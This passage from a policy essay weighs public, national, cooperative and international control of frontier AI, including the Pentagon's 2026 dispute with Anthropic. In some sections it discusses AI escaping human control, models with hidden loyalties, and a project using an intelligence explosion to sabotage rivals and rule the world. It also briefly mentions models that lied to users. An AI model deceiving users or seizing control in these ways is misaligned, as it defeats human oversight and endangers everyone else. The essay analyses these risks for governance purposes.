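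Neither plan would do much to preserve people's bargaining power, because neither would bind the employers, ministries and armies that use AI. The Sanders fund would also give the government income that did not depend on anyone's work. At first this would be about 7% of federal revenue, far below the 30% that oil provides in Norway. If AI companies grew tenfold while wages and the taxes on them shrank, the United States would resemble the rentier states that Drago and Laine describe. Congress could then reduce the payments to citizens, unless the law gave each person a right to them.

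A 5% stake without votes would offer no protection against a coup, and the deal behind it might draw a company and a president closer together. The bill's effect would depend on who controlled the commission. Independent directors could insist on audits for hidden loyalties and find out who was using the most capable internal models. Directors loyal to the president could give him access to every leading American developer at once, which he lacks while the companies have separate private owners. The bill gives the minority party's commissioners no power to inspect a company on their own, so a majority of four could prevent the other three from finding out about that access.

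## Government-run AI development

A government that ran frontier AI could combine it with powers no company has, such as the power to tax, make arrests and command an army. The case for public control holds only if this would not concentrate power more dangerously than private ownership does. The answer depends partly on how the government takes charge, and people use "nationalisation" for three different arrangements.

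In full nationalisation, the state buys or seizes AI developers and appoints their managers. It could keep several of them competing, as China does with its large state-owned banks. In a single national project, the government merges the developers or shuts down all but one, so that only one organisation trains frontier systems. A private contractor might still run that organisation. Under state direction, companies stay privately owned, but officials make important decisions for them through contracts, orders and emergency powers.

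A government can direct AI companies without creating a new institution, and American officials have already tried to. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The 1950 law lets the government require companies to fill orders for national defence.

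### Beating a rival or answering to citizens

Some supporters of government-run AI are nationalists who want their country to have the most powerful systems before a rival does. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that private start-ups could not protect such systems from Chinese spies and that the government would end up running the work. He also thought it was safer to rely on constitutional checks than on a chief executive's good intentions. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

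The point about spies is strong, because few companies can hold off a foreign intelligence service alone. But a project could achieve the nationalist aim without giving citizens any say in it. If a president used a secret system to beat China and then to stay in office, the project would have given nationalists what they asked for but failed completely by the democratic standard.

Democratic oversight and security against rival states conflict most over secrecy. Opposition legislators need to know what a system can do before they can object to a plan for using it, and a rival state wants the same information. A government that cares mainly about the rival will disclose as little as possible to either.

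Emergency powers create a similar conflict. Under a 2018 procurement law, a US agency must normally notify a supplier and hear its side before excluding it as a security risk. The head of the agency can postpone both steps if an urgent national security interest requires it, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March and let it contest the decision afterwards. The judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion in the meantime. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

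Courts have good reasons to be cautious about overruling generals in wartime. During an intelligence explosion, though, officials could claim that nearly every decision was urgent, and a court's review months later might concern a system several generations out of date.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines the single national project in detail. Davidson and Hadshar define "centralisation" as only one organisation doing the main training of frontier systems. Even a strict regulator that licensed several developers would not count. They treat "Western" as more or less meaning American, because they expect no serious contenders outside the United States and China.

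A single project would stop American companies from racing one another, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the benefit to be smaller than it sounds. Regulation could also slow such a race, and teams within one large project might race each other too. Competition also has some good effects, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

Pooling all American compute in a government project might lengthen the country's lead over China in AI, which would give it time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

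Security is the best argument for a single project. It would leave fewer systems to defend, with more money and government expertise behind each one. In the published replies to Davidson and Hadshar, one critic gave the example of a thief with a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, which lowers the chance against each to 33%. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is still 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance of theft from each would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one.

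The example assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently and that every stolen copy is equally useful. A single project would be a more tempting target, and attacks on it might begin earlier, before its defences were ready. A reply defending the two researchers predicted that the US government could give very strong protection to two to five projects. If so, the critic's percentages would all be lower and the case for merging weaker.

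### Whether more projects make AI safer

The same critic compared building a very advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. Every extra project adds another chance of disaster. If a single AI that escaped human control could destroy or dominate everyone, the world should build as few of these AIs as possible and check each one for danger first.

The opposite view is that one responsible project could make the others safe too. It might find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments and competitors had to act. If each project independently has a 40% chance of making its AI safe, adding projects improves the overall odds if one success is enough, but worsens them if one failure is fatal.

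| Number of projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Real projects would not be independent, because they use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. This dependence would bring both columns closer to 40% and make the number of projects matter less. The defender of several projects thought that one success would probably be enough for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation. The critic doubted that companies would share valuable discoveries with competitors. The critic later became somewhat more pessimistic, after several companies released models that lied to users and the users kept using them.

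The two had moved closer by the end of the exchange. The defender had become more worried about racing and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### Why they lean against a single project

Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI than they would in a competitive market. It would also be closer to the government. A president can monitor one project much more easily than five, and the project would gain access to the state's other resources. These conditions would make it easier for a head of state or a project leader to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

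The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project from lobbying, buying political advertising or investing in the media. But companies share their products because they would otherwise lose customers, while a national project would share its models only as long as the policy lasted. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its own rules once it became powerful enough.

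They conclude that centralisation is probably harmful, but their firmest claim is that nobody should be confident either way. Their judgement relies partly on their belief that AI has a less than 10% chance of escaping human control, which is lower than many of their critics estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept everything they write about power and still prefer a single, very careful project.

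Their critic also argued that the regulation they favour would amount to centralisation, because one central body would decide who may train which model and when. Such a regulator would be powerful, and a corrupt one could favour its friends. But a regulator that can only forbid training runs does not have the AI that others train, so it could not use that AI to write propaganda or command drones, as a national project could.

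Another respondent expected President Trump to put an American project under someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and so thought any centralisation in the near future would be a mistake. This objection is more practical than the others, and it applies to every government that might hold office during an intelligence explosion. People who design a national project have to assume that they will dislike some of its future leaders.

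Several readers also expected a government project to be slow. One blamed the slow progress of nuclear fusion since the 1960s on a faction that won most public funding for one type of reactor, leaving little for other designs. Another thought fusion had simply needed better magnets and electronics. The fusion example is weak evidence about AI, and slowness could even be useful as long as a less accountable rival did not overtake the project.

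### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far the government could direct a private AI company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift most restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract.

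On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, a figure that went unrebutted.

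The Pentagon worried that it could not rely on a tool whose maker might object during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

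Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found much less cause for concern. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Nobody disputed that once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down, or see what soldiers typed into it.

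However, Anthropic decides how to train the next model. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a future Claude to refuse military work. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which makes a hidden refusal less likely but does not rule it out.

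### Where the law stands

The two courts applied different laws. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a military system, while the law before the appeals court refers to "any person". This difference may partly explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic, and that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut it off on Trump's orders. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier or to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

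In September, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing Pentagon business, and that the Pentagon had acted only after the company rejected a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. She had called it "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

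The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but under Judge Lin's ruling it cannot bar those contractors from using Claude in their other business.

This may change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that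 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who was checking whom

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". He was right that voters choose a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. A company that could decide which wars its country fought would have the kind of private power that public control is meant to prevent.

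But electing a president does not settle what the law should allow. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for AI, which can extract much more from the information already available about people. A search that no agency had the staff to carry out in 2015 might be easy in 2026 and still be legal. "All lawful uses" would then permit surveillance that Congress had never considered. A president's appointees and a private company were disputing a question that elected legislators should have answered.

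Anthropic's refusal was a limited check on the government. The restrictions were only written terms, and the company could not see whether the military followed them. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of its break with Anthropic. The refusal did bring the dispute into court, where employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers filed arguments supporting Anthropic.

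A private company's ability to restrain the state by refusing its demands depends on how far the company is ahead of its competitors. By April the government, which had called Anthropic a security threat, was discussing the company's new model, Mythos, with it, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. A developer with a system that nobody else could match might be able to dictate terms to the army. If five developers were equal, an army refused by one could go to another. Competition therefore weakens private ownership as a check on the state, but it also reduces the danger that private ownership poses to democracy.

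### How the Chinese state directs its developers

China's government owns stakes in AI companies, and even a small stake can give it influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao AI models. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In the United States, a 5% non-voting stake in OpenAI would bring in far more money but much less influence.

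Funding gives officials further influence. In early 2025 the Chinese state set up a national fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) for AI investment, in addition to its much larger existing funds for chips. Regulation also applies to companies that take no state money. Since August 2023, firms offering chatbots and similar services to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" in the content they generate, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

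Chinese AI companies still compete fiercely, so state direction has not turned Chinese AI into a single project. But it has given the government influence over the answers citizens get from AI, and those citizens cannot vote the government out. A democracy that copied these methods would still have elections, but a governing party could use the same board seats and approval rules to weaken its opponents before the next election.

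### Political abuse and poor management

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warn that government control would produce politicised AI, surveillance and favouritism towards well-connected companies. The Anthropic dispute gives these warnings some support. Trump called the company "woke" when he cut it off, and Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of it, but the appeals court's majority disagreed about the motive.

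Supporters of nationalisation can reply, as the People's Policy Project did, that the government owned no part of Anthropic. They can also point out that private AI already has built-in values. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

That reply is fair about politicised AI but less convincing about surveillance, because a company that learns someone's political views cannot arrest them. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and used many more informers to watch a population of 16 million. AI could do much of that work without recruiting anyone who might talk or refuse. A government could also buy the tools from private companies, but if it ran the developer, it would not have to find a willing seller.

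There is fairly clear evidence that state-owned companies are generally less efficient than private ones. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter's 2001 survey of research on privatisation concluded that private firms were more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned firms. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song's *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (2015) found more mixed results in China between 1998 and 2007. As the government closed or sold weak firms and reorganised the large ones, output per worker in state companies caught up with the private sector, but their output per unit of capital remained much lower.

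These studies mostly cover ordinary businesses, where the public wants more output for less money. But in frontier AI, a somewhat slower developer might be safer. Inefficiency could still do harm if it meant sloppy security or jobs for political allies. However, if a president wanted to misuse a state developer, a well-run one could be more dangerous than a badly run one, so even a well-run developer would need strong oversight.

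### What would make a national project democratic

The legislature, not the defence ministry, would have to decide whether to allow the most dangerous uses of AI. It could vote on whether AI may search citizens' data in bulk, or whether a weapon may select and attack a person without a human decision, and the result would bind the project. If no law covered a new use of that kind, the project would have to wait for a vote.

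The managers of a government-run AI project would need a legal right to challenge an order in court. A judge would have to rule within days, and an emergency order would lapse after perhaps a month unless legislators renewed it. The official who declared the emergency should not be able to extend it.

A government-run project without independent oversight would report to the same officials whose conduct most needed checking. Opposition legislators could therefore have the right to send security-cleared technical experts into the project without the majority's permission. The experts would need records of what the president and other senior officials had asked the most capable systems to do, and enough access to test those systems for hidden loyalties.

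Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting a central project to training models and testing their safety. Several companies would adapt slightly less advanced versions and sell access to them. Outsiders would then have AI good enough to examine the project's work. The army and the intelligence services could be customers but would have no part in appointing the project's managers.

All these rules could fail if the people running the project ignored them, so at least one restraint has to be technical. For example, starting a large training run or unlocking the most capable model could require separate digital keys held by the project's director, a legislative committee with opposition members, and an inspector appointed by the courts. A president who wanted to use the system alone would then have to persuade or overpower people outside the presidential chain of command.

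## Cooperatives, trusts and public AI services

Some supporters of public control would spread ownership of frontier AI among cooperatives, trusts or public laboratories rather than give it to a national government, so that no president or chief executive could command all of these bodies. They would need a great deal of money to build frontier systems, and owning a much weaker system would give them little control over the people who run the strongest ones.

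### Worker and user cooperatives

In a worker cooperative, the employees own the business and each has one vote, however much money they have invested. Furendal suggests that governments could give AI start-ups financial incentives to organise this way, or help employees acquire shares in existing companies. Employee shares give workers much less control, because votes normally depend on the number of shares held. OpenAI's staff, for example, already own part of the company but do not run it.

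The members of a worker cooperative could vote to refuse a military contract or delay a dangerous model. This right might become more valuable as AI took over research. OpenAI's employees had leverage in 2023 because the company needed their labour, but cooperative members would keep their votes even when AI could do their jobs, provided that losing a job did not also end their membership.

The members of an AI cooperative would be a few thousand specialists whom the public could not replace. An essay in Jacobin on democratising AI proposes starting with whom the technology affects, and how deeply. By that test, translators and call-centre workers have at least as good a claim to a vote as AI researchers. Once the cooperative no longer needed extra workers, its members would also have a reason to admit nobody new, since each newcomer would take a share of the profits. After an intelligence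 explosion, they could become a small class of very rich owners.

A cooperative would also find it hard to raise money. It can borrow or ask its members to contribute, but it can't sell investors control. To match the $110 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026, a cooperative of 5,000 members would need $22 million from each.

A user cooperative, owned by its customers, could have far more members. Members could ban advertising or the sale of their conversations. If 100 million people each paid $100 a year, the cooperative would raise $10 billion, about 2% of what the largest American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Most members, like small shareholders in a listed company, would have little reason to study the cooperative's decisions.

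Claassen (2025), in *Varieties of Social Ownership*, questions why reformers should rely on cooperatives alone when they could use a wider range of corporate forms. A wider range seems right for AI, because the people with the most at stake are often neither employees nor customers.

### AI that a community runs

AI developers already depend on software that no single company controls. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, gives the example of PyTorch, which they use for much of their large-scale training. A neutral foundation manages it, and anyone, including a government, can help develop it. Participants gain influence mostly by contributing work, which companies often pay for because they use the software.

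A community can share software easily because copying it costs almost nothing. Chips are harder to share because nobody else can use them during one person's training run. Volunteers could decide together what data to put into a model and how it should behave, but they would still need somebody's data centre to train it.

If they then published the weights, they could not refuse access to anyone, including people planning a cyberattack and richer developers who could use the model to improve their own systems.

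### Dorman's purpose trusts

In August 2026 the economist Peter Dorman argued in Jacobin for placing AI under purpose trusts, which would serve public aims instead of profit. Anthropic's trust already has a public aim, but its trustees choose their own successors. Dorman's earlier paper, *Social Equity Funds in a Pluralist Socialism*, describes a more democratic version in which citizens join and govern the funds.

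Each of Dorman's funds would have a declared purpose, such as protecting the environment or developing a poor region. It would buy shares in companies and use its shareholder votes to pursue that purpose. People could divide their support among several funds, for example 60% to one and 40% to another. Members would govern each fund, with one vote each. The law would hold a fund to its purpose, which would allow it, and sometimes require it, to refuse profitable business. Members would receive none of the profits, because Dorman thinks they would otherwise start to care more about payouts than about the purpose.

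Several funds would usually own each company. Dorman imagines a mining company owned partly by a regional fund that wants jobs and partly by an environmental fund that wants to close the mine. At an AI developer, a fund devoted to safety might want to delay a model that a medical research fund wanted immediately. The funds would have to compromise, and no single official could make the decision alone.

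Dorman prefers this to state ownership partly because voters may have some influence over legislators, but much less over the officials several levels down who make many of the decisions. A government that owns companies can also relax the rules on insolvency whenever one runs out of money.

Each fund's own money would depend on how many supporters it had and how well its investments did. Dorman leaves the balance between the two to trial and error, but it would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Suppose two funds have equal membership and equally valuable shares, and then one fund's AI shares rise tenfold while the other's shares stay the same. Distributing new money by membership alone would give each fund half, while distributing half by membership and half by share value would give the AI fund about 70%. Under the mixed rule, backing the fastest developer would bring a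 fund more money and therefore more votes, so it would be safer to count only members.

Foundations and trusts have owned ordinary companies successfully. According to The Hedgehog Review, the Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and relied on it to protect his brewery from his son's willingness to sacrifice quality for quick profits. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares, about 2% of the total, to one environmental body and the remaining shares to another. Dorman (2022), in *Patagonia*, welcomed this as very close to his own model, but acknowledged that few owners are so generous. For most companies, the state would have to transfer the shares.

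Sweden tried something similar. In 1975 the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed a 20% tax on profits to finance a union-run fund until it owned most of the country's capital. According to Dorman, the version Sweden eventually adopted exempted small firms, capped the fund's ownership at 40% and let the government choose its directors. After ten years it held 2.6% of the value of traded companies, and Sweden closed it soon afterwards. Meidner had the support of a powerful labour movement, which Dorman's funds would not have in the United States.

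Even if trusts owned every share of a developer, its managers would still hold the weights and direct their use. Bargaining between the trusts could also take months, and what happened in the meantime would need to be decided in advance. If managers could go ahead until the trusts agreed to stop them, disagreement would leave the managers in charge. Requiring three-quarters of the votes to approve a large training run would mean that disagreement delayed the run instead.

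### The American case for a public option

A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, has made one of the most detailed cases for an AI version. Its 2024 paper *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal) proposes that the government build and own data centres, train its own models and hire its own experts. It also proposes regulating private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

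Taxpayers would fund the service, and voters would control it through elected officials. Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, expects this to give the public a say in decisions that companies now make privately, such as whether to train on copyrighted work and when to license a model for policing. A public agency could refuse a private customer on such grounds, but refusing the government would be much harder unless the law gave the agency the same kind of right to challenge orders that a national project would need.

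The United States has made a small start with the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. But as Sitaraman and Parek (2025) point out in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, donate most of these resources. Sitaraman and Parek worry that governments which rely on such companies will become dependent on them and never learn to do the work themselves. New York's Empire AI is more independent, since the state pays for a computing centre and leaves the technical decisions largely to scientists at partner universities.

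Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that if AI becomes dangerously powerful, public employees should be the first to encounter it. They reason that these employees would work in a closed, classified facility and have less incentive to release a system too early, and that the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. The argument has some force, but it requires the government to be ahead of the companies, so it supports a national frontier project more than a public option that runs behind them. A classified facility would also keep out most of the people who are supposed to hold those employees accountable, although the paper calls for independent oversight.

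Lockwood, an engineer in the AI infrastructure business, doubts that the government could hire enough people. He expects experts to keep leaving for industry until the government offers competitive pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace culture that supports the best performers. He calls it unrealistic for the public sector to build its own version of what the whole industry has built. But he praises America's public supercomputing programmes, which often use contractors. A contractor runs the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example. A public AI laboratory run this way could pay more than the civil service, although the government would still need someone who understood the contractor's work.

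### What Switzerland has built

Switzerland has a public AI model called Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, and first released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers publish the weights, training data and code, so outsiders can check how they made the model. The licence lets anyone run and adapt Apertus, even commercially, so the developers cannot choose who uses it.

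EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the model and related research were given more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also provided money. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU hour, 10 million hours would cost $25 million.

Apertus performs far below the leading private models. On the intelligence index in LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, the 2025 version scores 7.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 60.2. In coding, they score 1.9 and 59.1. GPT-5.5 came out seven months later, which explains some of the gap, but it is no longer at the frontier.

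Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it reasons better than the first version and also understands images and audio. It is meant to give organisations AI they can inspect and trust. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it was not meant to compete with private frontier models. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements.

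### How far apart the budgets are

The United Kingdom's sovereign AI fund, set up in 2026, has about $675 million. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, roughly 600 times as much.

| Money | Amount | Share of the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Four US companies' AI infrastructure, 2025 | $420 billion | 100% |
| US federal research budget, all subjects | $200 billion | 48% |
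| New investment OpenAI announced in February 2026 | $110 billion | 26% |
| UK sovereign AI fund | $675 million | 0.16% |
| Computing for Apertus and related research, at $2.50 an hour | $25 million | 0.006% |

These figures are not all annual budgets for the same thing, and the four companies use their data centres to serve customers as well as to train models. But no plausible adjustment for these differences would make the British fund or Apertus comparable to a frontier developer.

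Falling costs help a small public developer, though slowly. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the cost of training an equally good model fell as quickly, which is uncertain, a developer with one six-hundredth of the leaders' budget could match today's frontier in about two and a half years. That may be good enough for many public services when AI progress is steady. But in the earlier illustration of an intelligence explosion, a rival only six months behind the leader was at a thirtyfold disadvantage after 27 months.

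### What a service behind the frontier can do

A public service can guarantee access to AI. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, note that the European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies but gives citizens no right to use AI. A private provider can raise its prices or cut off a customer, but a hospital or newspaper that can run a public model on its own computers has an alternative. That protects people's independence even if the public model performs poorly.

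It also keeps some experts outside the companies. People who have trained a model are better able to recognise a misleading safety report or an overpriced contract. They could not test an unreleased frontier model without access to it, but if a law gave inspectors access, the inspections would need people with this expertise.

The third use is to set a standard. In their June essay in Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose two measures instead of public shareholding. Taxes, perhaps on the energy that data centres use, would share the wealth. A public option would influence companies' behaviour by offering a baseline they had to match or beat to win customers.

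A public AI service could work where a modest model is good enough. LLMBase lists Apertus, a public model, at about $1.34 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and GPT-5.5 at $11.25. An office that mostly needs translation might choose Apertus because it is cheaper and more transparent. A software company is unlikely to choose it, because GPT-5.5 scores much higher on coding.

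The bigger limitation is that a public option restrains companies only by competing for their customers. It therefore cannot stop a leading developer from extending its lead by using an unreleased system to speed up its own research, because that system would have no customers. For the same reason, it cannot restrain a small group using secret AI to plan a coup.

### Whether shared public compute could close the gap

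Limited funds and a limited supply of chips would make it hard for governments to catch up by buying more, even if, as supporters could argue, the public sector is behind because it has too few chips. Congress could spend the entire federal research budget on AI, leaving nothing for medicine or physics, and still have less than half of what the four companies spent in 2025.

Sharing the compute also limits what each user can train. If a thousand university teams divide a data centre equally, each gets a thousandth of it, while a company can devote most of its compute to one training run. Shared compute is well suited to safety research and to checking published models. To catch up with the leading developer, the government would have to reserve nearly all the shared compute for one project, which would bring back the dangers of a single national developer.

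Public compute could also give the public more power over private AI developers. If developers had to rent most of their chips from public data centres, the owners of those data centres could refuse to run a dangerous project, even if they had no frontier AI of their own. Dividing the data centres among many regional bodies would prevent one government from using that power alone. But private companies currently own most of the compute and could carry on without public data centres.

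### Buying a developer after it fails

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed that the government take over both companies if investors abandoned them. Schneier and Sanders thought this could happen because new models cost a great deal to train and lose most of their value within months, while Chinese competitors give similar ones away. The government would split each company in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like electricity or water utilities.

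Unlike Apertus, this could give the public a frontier developer immediately, along with the staff who know how to build the next model. The regional utilities are the most promising part. But utilities normally have to serve every paying customer, and Sitaraman and Pascal want similar neutrality rules for AI infrastructure. The law would need an exception allowing a utility to refuse an unsafe training run.

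The opportunity may never come. Three months after the essay, Anthropic completed its stock market listing, and OpenAI was still raising money privately. If the two companies did fail, the government might not get many data centres, because both rent much of their compute from larger companies. Google could keep funding its own AI from advertising and take the lead.

The proposal also depends on timing. A developer that investors abandoned during an intelligence explosion would probably have already lost the race. The proposal would matter most if the government bought the developers after a crash and AI research sped up a few years later. But by Schneier and Sanders's reasoning, the weights it had bought would be nearly worthless by then, so Congress would have had to keep paying for expensive new models to keep up.

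Schneier and Sanders do not want the laboratories to do that. They consider the pursuit of artificial general intelligence fanciful and antisocial, would limit training according to its cost and public benefit, and would pay researchers civil service salaries. These priorities are reasonable for a public service and might slow a race if every leading developer followed them. If Google or a Chinese company kept going, the public laboratories would fall behind, and some of their best researchers would probably leave for that company.

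## Public control shared between countries

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Even if they controlled frontier AI democratically, with fair elections and inspectors who saw everything, the other 96% would have no vote on it.

People already live with foreign decisions they cannot vote on, such as American interest rates. They rely on their own governments to bargain, pass laws and, as a last resort, defend them. At a summit on AI safety in November 2026, an interviewer asked the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She answered that this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a switch would let Barbados stop using an American system but would not affect how Americans used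 it, and an intelligence explosion could leave small countries unable to defend themselves against that use.

### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought argues that one AI project could end up ruling the world. If developers learn how to make AI follow instructions reliably, somebody has to write the instructions and decide what happens when they are unclear. The obvious candidate is the project's board. The board would then control the AI and also its successors, because the AI would build them. If an intelligence explosion put the project far enough ahead, it could use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building a comparable system. The board might then choose to publish the weights or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

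This requires a fast and lasting explosion that depends little on outsiders, and it also requires other governments to act too late. Their threats could work only if they knew what the project had achieved. In the earlier illustration, the leader's advantage grew from 3.5 times to 30 times in nine months, so keeping a breakthrough secret for that long could be decisive. If progress were slower or more visible, other countries would have time to bargain for access.

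Forethought calls the scenario speculative, and any of its conditions could fail. But the scenario is still a good reason to be careful about how a project makes decisions, because rules written for a research programme could end up governing everyone.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to either a single government or a global democracy. It doubts that the United States would accept a global vote. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

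Forethought compares how much moral diversity different arrangements would include by counting the people represented in powers of ten. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight powers of ten, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. This comparison is misleading as a measure of fairness, because the second step would give a say to more than seven billion people.

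### A research laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the American scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted countries to fund ambitious research together and share the results worldwide.

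*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that such a laboratory might lend compute to any large research project, build AI for medicine or clean energy, or study how to keep AI under control. According to the paper, an international body would probably have fewer legitimacy problems than a company or a national project, especially if its members are democratically accountable and come from every region.

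If the host country seized a laboratory that only did safety research, it would gain little beyond some chips. If the laboratory trained frontier models, the host would also get the weights. A small host such as Switzerland would be less able to exploit the weights, but also less able to stop a large power from taking them.

A CERN for AI would have no authority over countries that stayed outside. If the United States and China kept their own developers, it would be a better-funded version of Apertus, useful to the public but unable to restrain whoever was ahead. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up something similar, a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models with more than €1 billion in initial funding. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The four American companies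 that spent the most on AI infrastructure in 2025 together spent several hundred times that amount.

### A single project with a world monopoly

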